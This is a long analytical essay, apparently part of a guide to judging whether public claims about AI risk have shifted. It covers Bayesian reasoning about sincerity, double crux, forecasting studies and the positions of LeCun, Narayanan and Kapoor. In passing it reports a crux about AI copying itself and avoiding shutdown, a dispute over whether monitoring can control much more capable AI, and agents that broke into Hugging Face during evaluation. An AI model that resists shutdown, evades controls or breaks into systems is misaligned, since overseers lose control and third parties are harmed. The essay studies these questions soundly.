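A critic whose suspicion began at 10 per cent should therefore raise it only to about 14 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the result depends mainly on the ratio between them.

| Insincere speakers who shift | Sincere speakers who shift | Suspicion after a shift, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 40% | 60% | 7% |

The last row is more plausible than it may look. A spokesman who has rehearsed one line with his employer's lawyers might repeat it for years, while an honest academic who is thinking aloud might contradict herself within a few hours. If insincere people generally behave like the spokesman, a shift is weak evidence of sincerity.

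Several shifts by the same person are weaker evidence of insincerity than one might expect, because they are rarely independent. Someone who uses "AI" loosely, for example, will probably do so in every interview. If four shifts were independent and each multiplied the odds of insincerity by 1.5, the probability of insincerity would rise from 10 to 36 per cent, but related shifts would raise it less.

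### When motive is evidence

Some facts about a speaker justify more suspicion. Yampolskiy argues that many AI researchers and executives have an obvious conflict of interest, because their careers, funding and stock options depend on developing AI without restrictions. He also reports that senior researchers contacted the people who wrote a paper about deliberately malevolent AI, out of concern for its effect on research funding. This shows that the researchers cared about funding, but it doesn't show that they thought the paper was wrong.

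A financial interest is a reason to start with a suspicion above 10 per cent, but it doesn't prove insincerity. Yampolskiy quotes Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. The man Sinclair describes fails to understand because of his salary, so he isn't lying. People who warn of AI risk may also have salaries that depend on it, so critics of either side need to apply the same standard to both.

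Internal documents can provide much stronger evidence of dishonesty. Yampolskiy compares the AI industry with tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and with oil companies that rejected concerns about the climate "despite knowing better". He cites no documents for either case, but they exist for tobacco. A 1969 memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson contained the line "Doubt is our product", and in 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major companies had spent decades deceiving the public about the dangers of smoking. The case against them rested on what they knew and wrote in private. Anyone who accuses an AI company of similar deception needs similar evidence from that company, because the tobacco case shows only that such deception can happen.

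Private statements that contradict public ones are the most useful evidence about whether an individual is sincere. Suppose an executive tells a parliamentary committee in March that her company's model can't help anyone attack a power station, although she had e-mailed her board in February to say that it could. If 30 per cent of insincere speakers left such an e-mail, and only 0.5 per cent of sincere ones appeared to have done so, finding it would raise the probability that she was insincere from 10 per cent to 87 per cent, even if she had never changed her position in public.

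The two statements have to be about the same thing, though, and their order matters. If she e-mailed the board after speaking to the committee, she might have learned of the danger in between. People also exaggerate, joke and test ideas in private, so one sarcastic message proves little.

A speaker's motive matters most when the audience has to take their word for something. If an executive says that secret tests found no danger, listeners can't check the tests, and her stock options are a good reason to want an independent opinion. Her motive matters less if she says that a published survey found most experts unconcerned, because listeners can read the survey themselves.

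### "Denialism"

Yampolskiy uses the word "denial", which many people will hear as an accusation about motive. He adapts a definition of climate change denial to define *AI risk denial* as denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. But he calls sceptics "very smart, ethical human beings", and he grants that "skepticism" is a reasonable label for doubts about future superintelligent systems, because the evidence about them is weaker and nobody can test machines that don't yet exist.

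Even so, readers who know the word from arguments about climate change or the Holocaust will expect a denier to be ignoring overwhelming evidence, probably for bad reasons. Experts agree much less about AI risk. In Field's survey, 43 per cent of the experts agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, although far more than half thought researchers should be concerned about them.

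Yampolskiy also says that denial is often implicit, as when people accept the science but don't act on it. By that standard, an engineer who worries about AI but still works on it is in denial, whatever she says in public.

He proposes education as the remedy because he thinks an intelligent person would find it difficult to study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced of its scientific merits. This belief makes it hard for him to accept that an informed critic may simply disagree. Such critics seem to exist. Among the people in Field's survey who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29 per cent (only about seven people) still expected future AIs to be tools without goals or drives of their own.

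## Asking questions that fix a claim

Several verdicts on the radio commentator depended on guesses about what he meant. A critic who can talk or write to him doesn't have to guess, because she can ask him:

1. *What exactly is the claim?* She restates it, and keeps changing the wording until he accepts it.
2. *By when, how likely, and for which systems?*
3. *Does the earlier claim still stand?*
4. *What should people do, and which finding would change that advice?*

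She then writes down his answers and lets him check them. The order matters because a date or percentage is useless until both of them know what it refers to.

| What she wants to know | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| The claim | "Do you mean that …? If not, how would you put it?" |
| The date | "By what year would it no longer surprise you?" |
| The probability | "Roughly what chance would you give it?" |
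| The systems | "Is that about today's chatbots, or anything people might build?" |
| The earlier claim | "Before the break you said 'never'. Do you still think so?" |
| The advice | "If you're right, what should governments do?" |
| A change of mind | "What could happen by 2030 that would make you advise something else?" |

Suppose the critic had asked these questions on 3 March, when the commentator weakened his claim from "never" to "not for decades". She asks whether he means that no machine will do office work as well as people. He says he means everything people do, including plumbing. She proposes "no machine will be able to do every job that people do", and he accepts that, adding that he means any machine people might build. He gives a one in five chance that a machine that can do every job will arrive within twenty years, and even odds within thirty. When she asks about "never",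 he says he shouldn't have said it.

His answer about "never" corrects the claim, whereas on the radio he had only retreated from it. His other answers are just as useful. One chance in five is quite high for something he had said was decades away. When she asks what would make him tell governments to prepare now, he says a robot that could rewire his house. But an AI system could break into a power company's computers without being able to rewire anything. His forecast about machines that can do every job is therefore poor evidence about machines that can do a few dangerous ones, which neither of them had noticed on the radio.

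He might have answered that nothing would change his advice, and that needn't be stubbornness. If he thinks present harms should come first whatever machines can do, she should instead ask how he compares those harms with AI risk. If he declines to give a probability, she should record that rather than supply a number for him.

People who warn about AI use vague words too. At a conference in June 2026, Shapira (2026) claimed that "godlike" AI was coming soon, and an audience member asked what "soon" meant. Shapira said it could mean the next ten years, and that he would still call 2050 "pretty soon". The audience member doubted that such AI would exist in ten years but was less sure about twenty, and concluded that they mostly agreed.

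### Making a fair accusation

Asking whether an earlier claim still stands accuses nobody of anything. Sometimes a critic does want to say that two claims conflict, and the argumentation theorist Dima Mohammed has set out when that is fair. *The reasonableness of responses to an accusation of inconsistency* reports three conditions:

- The accuser has good grounds for attributing both commitments to the accused.
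- The charge is clear enough for the accused to understand which commitments conflict, and that the accuser wants him to give one of them up.
- The accused is free to accept the charge or reject it.

An accuser can easily overstate a commitment, as Jon Sopel did when he interviewed Alan Duncan about nuclear power. Sopel played a clip in which Duncan called nuclear power a last resort "in many respects". He then summed this up as "It has to be the last option" and told Duncan that he had been "completely different". Duncan therefore had to answer for a stronger claim than the one viewers had just heard. If Sopel had instead followed the clip by asking, "Do you still think that?", Duncan could not have complained about the wording.

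An accuser has to leave the accused free to stand by what he said, though other people might not. According to the chapter, Duncan could not have gone back to his old position because his party leader had come out in favour of nuclear energy that same week. The question was still fair, although this made it awkward for him.

A commentator who moves from "never" to "not for decades" has not contradicted himself, because "never" entails "not for decades". If a critic accuses him of contradicting himself, he can correctly deny it, and listeners may decide that he has nothing to explain. The critic should ask which of the two claims he is defending.

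His later remark, "I only say present harms come first", conflicts with what he said earlier. She could ask, "You say your only claim is that present harms come first, but ten minutes ago you said machines would never match people. Do you take that back, or are you claiming both?" He can withdraw the earlier claim, keep it and drop the "only", or deny the conflict by explaining that "only" referred to his practical advice.

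### Double crux

The question of what would change someone's advice works better when both people answer it. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American organisation that teaches reasoning skills, developed a technique for this called *double crux*. A *crux* for an opinion is another belief it depends on, so someone who changed their mind about the crux would also change their mind about the opinion. A double crux is a statement that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both.

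To find a shared crux, the two people first state their disagreement precisely. Each then looks for their own cruxes, and they compare them until they find one in common. If they can't check it directly, they look for something they can check that would be evidence about it.

The robot that could rewire a house is a crux for the commentator but not for his critic, who would be worried even without it, so they keep looking for a crux they share. He thinks governments could prepare for very capable machines in about three years, while she thinks it would take twenty. Each would change position on accepting the other's estimate. He would tell governments to start now, since he gives even odds of such machines within thirty years, and she would be content to wait. They can now look up how long governments took to set up inspections of nuclear plants or rules for aircraft, which is a more promising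 subject than whether machines will "match people".

In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien calls the account of the technique preliminary and tentative, and CFAR has called an earlier version more of a folk recipe than a cake. Sabien's colleague Dan gave examples of disagreements he expected the technique to suit, all between people in the same community or working on the same project, such as two co-founders deciding what their company should focus on. Opponents on television rarely have that much in common. One commenter on the original *Double Crux* post suspected that the crux might matter little, and that the technique may help mainly by giving people something to do other than try to win.

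### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a much bigger search for cruxes about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

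The participants debated online for eight weeks and had moderated video calls in which they summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They all forecast whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
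|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The debate contributed little to the small convergence on existential catastrophe. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had reacted to AI risk. Both sides could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. Such limited changes of mind aren't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, found that about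 34 per cent reported a change in beliefs, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

The sceptics' answers show why every question should specify a date and a severity. Their median estimate rose from about 0.1 to 1 per cent when the event was the death of most people instead of extinction or permanent collapse. It reached 30 per cent when the period was a thousand years and the outcomes included a halving of the population and widespread misery. A sceptic could therefore give the lowest figure to one journalist and the highest to another without changing their view. Sceptics and concerned participants also agreed that very capable AI was likely this century, but they differed over how soon it would take control of the future from people. The median sceptic's date was 2450, and the median concerned participant's was 2045.

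Many of these sceptics were not dismissing the risk. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. Another thought a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same response as a 25 per cent chance.

### What makes a strong crux

Rosenberg and colleagues used "crux" for something more gradual than CFAR does. Their cruxes were questions that would mostly be settled by 2030, and they measured how far the answer to each would be expected to move a person's forecast for 2100. In one of their examples, Alice gives existential catastrophe a 20 per cent chance. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if it does, she will raise her forecast to 28 per cent. She must then lower it to about 15.7 per cent if it doesn't, because the two possibilities have to average out to her present view:

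0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%.

A critic can use the same rule in conversation. If a speaker says that a finding would alarm him, its absence should reassure him at least slightly. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1 per cent chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that he will later raise his estimate to 1 per cent. So when a critic asks a confident speaker what would change his mind, he should name something he thinks is unlikely, and it would be unfair of her to treat that as an evasion.

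The strongest shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. If one did, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent. But the sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely, so most of the expected convergence came from concerned participants who would become less worried if no group reported one.

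Rosenberg and colleagues work this through for two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, started at 0.2 per cent and Yael at 22.9 per cent, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. A positive finding would widen the gap, raising Yael to 30.5 per cent and leaving Blake almost unchanged. A negative finding would lower Yael to 19.4 per cent. On average, the answer should narrow the gap by about one percentage point.

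Some favourite topics of debate were even less informative. Learning whether American economic growth would average 4 per cent or more, or whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release, would not have changed the median person's view in either group. Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics trusted superforecasters, and the concerned group trusted five named researchers on AI alignment. It is reasonable to tell a critic that you would worry if people like you started worrying, but that answer gives the critic no new argument to examine.

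The study was small, and the organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so its percentages don't describe sceptics in general. But it suggests that careful questions are more useful for locating a disagreement than for ending it.

### Later panels

The sceptics in the collaboration had come from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 report, checked the tournament's forecasts on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well, so their short-term records give little reason to prefer either group's forecast for 2100.

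METR (2025) and the Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how fast AI would advance, and how society would change, if certain developments occurred. Such questions are useful in public debate too, because a speaker can answer them without accepting that the developments will happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey that began in 2025, questions experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round in which panellists forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive and updated their first-round answers to a question about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating a question in the same words is the simplest way to find out whether people have changed their minds. In a later round, which the Institute describes in *Forecasting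 Major Risks from AI*, it asked separately about a catastrophe from any source that kills more than a tenth of humanity and one that AI directly causes.

Even professional forecasters can lose track of what they asked. The Institute asked panellists to estimate what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030. It first reported the average estimates as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios. But an expert could be sure that a quarter of the panel would pick the fastest scenario without giving that scenario a one in four chance. Readers pointed out the mistake and the Institute corrected its report, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

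### When the questions go wrong

A critic who insists on a probability may get one that means very little. One participant in the 2023 collaboration said a forecast depended so much on who would judge the outcome that it was "essentially meaningless". The lowest forecast among the sceptics rose from one in a billion at the start to one in a million at the end. That thousandfold increase would hardly affect what anyone should do. A range, such as "between one in ten and one in a hundred", is often the most a speaker can honestly offer.

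Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests adding two questions to the request for a probability: how strong is the evidence that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die on which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. You might guess a one in three chance of rolling a star, but anywhere from one to four of the six faces could have one. Similarly, two people may both put the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent when one has good evidence on both sides and the other has almost none on either. Lohn can express this difference in three numbers, for certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. In conversation, these would be as hard to justify as the 25 per cent, so it is better to ask people to describe their evidence. The probability is still worth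 asking for, because anyone deciding whether to pay for a precaution needs at least a rough one.

The questions are also unfair if only one person has to answer them. A critic might hold the commentator to an exact claim, then keep switching between objections about unintelligent machines and objections about highly intelligent ones. The commentator should be able to ask whether the critic still stands by the earlier objection. Taking objections one at a time, as Shapira does in *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*, makes such switches easier to notice.

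To an audience, a speaker who says "probably not, though I'd give it one chance in five" may sound less sure of himself than an opponent who says "never", even if the first speaker has thought about it much harder. Politicians have particular reason to worry about this. *The reasonableness of responses to an accusation of inconsistency* claims that politicians who keep giving people cause to doubt their consistency seem indecisive and unprincipled. A critic who wants straight answers can help by treating a correction as an ordinary part of the conversation. Replying "Thanks, that's clearer" makes the next correction easier, while "So you admit you were wrong!" discourages later guests from making one.

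Some formats penalise concessions whatever the critic does. If the organisers declare a winner, as they did at the 2023 Munk Debate on AI, conceding a point may help the other side win. At Shapira's conference session, the audience could raise flags to replace a challenger. They replaced one just after Shapira conceded that godlike AI might take until 2032, so the challenger could not ask what followed from that.

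Written exchanges avoid much of this, because people can reread what they wrote and take a day to answer. If the debate has to be broadcast, the producer could ask each guest beforehand for a one-sentence claim that includes a date, and the presenter could read both claims out before the argument starts.

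## Three public dismissals examined

Most readers of a dismissal can't question the person who made it, so they have to work from statements with known dates. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made enough such statements for the five verdicts to be worth trying on them. The claim that advanced AI is far off has to be treated slightly differently, because many people have made it and they did not all change their minds at the same time.

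### Yann LeCun on language models, dates and control

LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company.

In a March 2023 talk, he showed a slide that called language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, doomed and "not controllable". He wanted researchers to build a different kind of system, one that plans its actions. That June, he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He said machines would become cleverer than people, but not for many years, and that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it".

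By June 2023, LeCun had made one claim about language models, one about when human-level AI would arrive, and one about whether it could be controlled. None of them entails another. Language models could be a dead end while some other design reaches human level next year, and human-level AI could be fifty years away and still be impossible to control when it comes. But the claims can all be true together, and LeCun held them at the same time. If he criticises language models one day and defends the safety of future AI the next, he is giving two parts of the same dismissal and hasn't changed his position.

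Later that month, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute debated Bengio and Max Tegmark of MIT in Toronto, opposing the resolution that AI research and development "poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). LeCun argued that engineers could give future systems objectives and guardrails that would keep them under human control.

The audience voted before and after the debate. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a forum post, gives the opening vote as 67 per cent for the resolution and 33 per cent against. According to The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023), only 3 per cent of the audience changed their opinions, while Global Nerdy, a technology blog, reports that LeCun and Mitchell's side gained 4 per cent. The final split was therefore about 64 to 36 or 63 to 37. LeCun and Mitchell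 won because they gained votes, although nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them.

We can learn very little about LeCun's claims from that result. If the totals moved by 3 points, 13 per cent of the audience could have moved towards him and 10 per cent away. The resolution also specified no date or probability, so a person who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could have voted for it because they considered that a threat, while another who put the chance at 5 per cent could have voted against.

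LeCun's opinion of language models has hardly changed since. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that they were "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence", and in September the French magazine Alliancy reported much the same view.

His dates are harder to classify. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that human-level AI would take "at least a decade" and probably much more. In October 2024 he said that it would take "several years if not a decade". The October claim is weaker because it allows for 2029 or so, while the March claim rules out anything before 2034. In an October post, he compared his estimate with one by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and added that he expected a long tail, meaning a real chance that it takes much longer. The post explains the new estimate but does not withdraw "at least a decade". It would be unfair to call the change a retreat, because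 he was not answering a critic. He may also have been speaking loosely in March.

Only some of his conclusions depend on when human-level AI arrives. In October 2023 he told the Financial Times that the debate about existential risk was "very premature" until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. The headline attributed to him the far stronger claim that AI would never threaten humans. Calling the debate premature is harder to defend if human-level AI might be only several years away. "You just don't build it" depends on developers recognising a danger and stopping, whenever that danger arises. The evidence that they would is mixed, since OpenAI paused work for a few weeks in 2026 and then released its model Astra anyway.

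LeCun regards language models as uncontrollable but too limited to threaten humanity, and expects their successors to be capable but controllable. Neither claim covers a system that is hard to control and good enough at a few things to do serious damage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came close to fitting that description, though a break-in is far less serious than human extinction.

| Date | Claim | Conclusion | Verdict |
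|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to September 2026 | Language models will not lead to human-level AI. | Researchers should build something else. | No shift |
| June 2023 | People can make advanced AI safe, or choose not to build it. | Fears of a takeover are ridiculous. | A separate layer, held from the start |
| March 2024 | Human-level AI is at least a decade away. | Most assumptions behind the doom scenarios are false. | Starting point for his dates |
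| October 2024 | It is several years away, if not a decade. | Nobody needs to fear dangerous AI soon. | Undetermined |

If LeCun said that "at least a decade" had been too long, the last verdict would change to correction. If he showed that in March he had been talking about something more demanding than human-level AI, it would change to clarification. If a recording showed him quietly switching to the shorter estimate after a critic attacked the longer one, it would change to retreat. The finding that his claims are layers would change if someone found that he had earlier said machines would never surpass people, and that he made the argument about control only after giving up that claim.

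### What "normal" means in "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect its economic effects to take decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products, and then people and institutions have to change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their factories.

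Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss only the case for special measures against a superintelligent machine, a concept they call "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They discuss accidents, misuse and inequality at length, and they want governments to act on these risks.

Many readers took "normal" to mean "nothing much". In September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their point was not "nothing to see here, move along". They admitted that they could have been more explicit about what "normal" didn't mean. They wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that they had wanted a contrast with the idea that AI is an exception to everything.

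The April text supports them. Its second sentence counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so readers should not have expected AI to be trivial. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, understood the word "normal" correctly. This point counts as a clarification, and the critics who thought otherwise had misread the essay.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a better objection to the word "normal". If machines became humanlike enough, people would argue about whether they were conscious and deserved legal rights, questions nobody has had to ask about electricity. This may be a good reason to choose another word, but it doesn't show that Narayanan and Kapoor changed what they meant by "normal".

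Their guide creates a different problem by calling the thesis "a very weak claim", almost a tautology to many readers. At its core, the thesis is that a long chain of events separates a more capable AI system from its effects on society, and that people can intervene along the way. But the April essay also makes several much stronger claims. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

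Narayanan and Kapoor's case is not a clear motte-and-bailey, because they don't defend only the weak claim when somebody attacks the strong ones. They repeat both predictions in the same guide and add that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". But they invite confusion by saying that anyone who shares their causal understanding subscribes to the thesis. Thompson accepts that AI will change the job market slowly, yet wants extraordinary regulation because of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for readers like him, since they say their economic and safety arguments barely overlap. The weak claim therefore fails the fixed-conclusion test as support for their advice against drastic policies, unless their separate argument about control also succeeds.

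In one respect the weak claim is stronger than the original. In April they saw benefits and risks as arising "primarily" from the deployment of AI rather than its development. In September they simplified this and dropped "primarily". The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was evaluating its agents, which is usually part of development, so it is a counterexample to the September wording but not to the April one. They could answer that connecting an agent to the internet is a kind of deployment, but then they could no longer say that deployment begins when customers get the product.

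### Six disputed theses

Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who expect superintelligence soon, replied in the summer of 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six theses:

1. AI will spread through society slowly.
2. There are strict limits on how fast AI can progress.
3. Superintelligence is either meaningless or impossible.
4. People can control AI well enough without aligning it.
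5. Some risks are "speculative", and policymakers can give them less priority.
6. People shouldn't prepare for risks that are too far off.

The fifth and sixth are partly inferences. Alexander and his colleagues say they are interpreting when they read the passage on speculative risks as advice to policymakers. Narayanan and Kapoor also gave no date. They wrote only that planning for the world after the next stage of AI would be as futile as predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Alexander and his colleagues guess from this comparison that they meant 50 to 100 years, and label the figure as a guess. That is the right way to fill in a missing premise, but a critic couldn't then accuse Narayanan and Kapoor of abandoning the figure.

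The dispute over superintelligence depends on what counts as human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained forecasters are already close to the "irreducible error", which remains however good a forecaster is because events are partly random. Alexander and his colleagues see no reason to put that limit at the human level. They argue that pundits looked like the best possible forecasters in 1980, but talented individuals then beat the pundits, and teams with better tools beat those individuals.

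A little arithmetic makes this easier to judge. Forecasters often use the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a lower score is better. If an event has a chance p on the available information and somebody forecasts q, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Skill at weighing the information affects only the first part. Suppose p is 0.7. A forecaster who says 0.6 can expect to score 0.22, and one who says 0.7 can expect 0.21, so perfect skill would improve the expected score by only 0.01.

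New information changes p itself. Suppose a deeper search would reveal, two times in three, that the chance is really 0.95, and otherwise that it is 0.2. The average is still 0.7, but a forecaster who has done the search can expect to score

⅔ × 0.95 × 0.05 + ⅓ × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.085.

Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that people weigh evidence about as well as anyone can, but a machine that finds more evidence could still outperform people.

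The guide replies that Alexander assumed a biological limit on human ability, when the April essay's whole argument was that people owe their power to tools. It adds that the irreducible error isn't fixed, and that advances in AI can improve human performance too. The essay already has a section on this, so the reply clarifies the original claim. The reply also shows how the prediction could become trivially true. If the human team could use the AI system itself, it would never do much worse than the system, because it could copy the system's forecasts. Both versions of the prediction allow the team only fairly simple tools.

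Narayanan and Kapoor set the terms for testing their claim about persuasion in advance. An experiment in which AI raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers would not refute that claim, because they had already written in April that people often give to charity willingly. Critics may still find their standard too demanding.

The argument about control depends on the argument about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor want audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what each system can access. Alexander and his colleagues agree that such measures are valuable while AI is near human level. They compare relying on these measures against much more capable AI to defending yourself against Israel's spy agency with a good password. An intelligence service also has to worry about whether its own staff are loyal, however good its computer security is. If AI never gets much more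 capable than people with tools, the comparison fails and ordinary controls might keep working.

The April essay is weakest in its treatment of speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when it may be zero and further research could settle whether it is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation wouldn't help much. Alexander and his colleagues answer that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too, with the middle half of estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus running from 16 to 40 per cent for a nuclear war before 2050. They add that nobody has a precise model of whether AI will erode social trust, yet Narayanan and Kapoor treat that risk as a real concern.

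Even if the distinction is sound, it doesn't justify neglecting the risk. Astronomers responded to a speculative 2 per cent chance of impact by measuring the asteroid's path more carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, because they want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal.

### Self-improvement and the later clarifications

The hardest change to classify concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument applied even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. In September they said it held even if AI improved its own abilities, because many limits on a system's power lie outside it. But in a footnote they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

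By July 2026 the qualification had moved from the footnote to the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one that self-improvement might cause.

The claim weakened from "it holds even with self-improvement" to "it holds unless self-improvement causes a break with the past", which the first version entails. Narayanan didn't present this as a change and, given the footnote, may not have thought of it as one. He still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor shouldn't be held to the new wording, because Narayanan gave the talk alone. The verdict has to be undetermined, because the September guide contains both the bold version and the doubt about it.

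Kapoor and Narayanan's policy advice has been steadier. In the May 2026 issue of their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they answered Thompson's call for extraordinary regulation. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts activity because of harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal government processes. They accept that precaution is sometimes justified but prefer making society more resilient. They warn that politicians who don't invest in resilience may be forced into more onerous and less effective restrictions.

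In the same reply they point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The April essay had already treated misuse separately, and recommended judging it by whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, so this point isn't an admission that the argument from slow adoption has failed.

| Date | Claim | Conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI is a normal technology in the sense that electricity is. | People can control it without drastic policies. | Starting point |
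| September 2025 | "Normal" never meant mundane or predictable. | People should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. | Clarification |
| September 2025 | Human ability includes people's tools. | AI still won't beat trained teams at forecasting. | Clarification |
| May 2026 | Misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. | Governments should invest in resilience first. | No shift |
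| July 2026 (Narayanan only) | The framework holds unless there is a discontinuity. | People should build skills that complement AI. | Undetermined |

Narayanan and Kapoor are turning the essay into a book, planned for 2027. The last verdict will become a correction if they write there that they once thought the framework would survive self-improvement and no longer do. If they instead write that it was never meant to survive self-improvement, readers should compare that claim with the September wording. Their change on forecasting would be worse than a clarification if an AI system beat trained teams and they then counted that system among the teams' simple tools.

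### How far off is "far off"?

Before ChatGPT, the claim that human-level AI might arrive before 2050 was a bold one. Helen Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, mentions a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to argue that the chance of it arriving by 2036 was more than 10 per cent. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes the debate of those years as sensible. People with "short timelines" thought advanced AI could come within 10 or 20 years and wanted to start preparing. People with "long timelines" saw no evidence that it would come within, say, 30 years, and concluded that everybody should work on bias, surveillance and bad working conditions instead. By 2025, according to Toner, industry leaders and traditional sceptics had converged on a range of three to twenty years.

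In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, published a typical dismissal from the earlier period, an article with the headline claim that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He had surveyed 80 leading AI researchers, of whom 67.5 per cent expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years and 25 per cent said it would never arrive. He had asked them when it would come, not whether it would be dangerous, so the headline's conclusion needed the premise that anything more than 25 years away is no threat.

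Part of the change since then is only the passing of time. "Thirty years away" in 2016 and "twenty years away" in 2026 both mean 2046, so a speaker who said both has not changed his forecast. If he now says ten years instead, the stated wait has fallen by twenty years, but his predicted date has moved by only ten, from 2046 to 2036. A record of timelines should therefore convert every "years away" into a calendar date.

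The definitions also change. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as a good example of someone with long timelines today. His median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. That is a different milestone from superintelligence, and probably an easier one, so it would be a mistake to compare his date directly with the answers in Etzioni's survey.

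The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a sceptic, has hardly moved his dates because he fixed them in advance. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he has reviewed every New Year since. He predicted that before 2050 no robot would understand people as well as a six-year-old does. In one review, he also writes that it takes "decades, essentially a human lifetime" to deploy a technology widely enough to reshape the world's economy. This is a claim about adoption, much like Narayanan and Kapoor's, and it gives little reassurance about a computer virus or a break-in, which can do harm without reshaping the economy. Brooks was writing about hype and investors, though, so it would be unfair to treat this as his argument about catastrophe.

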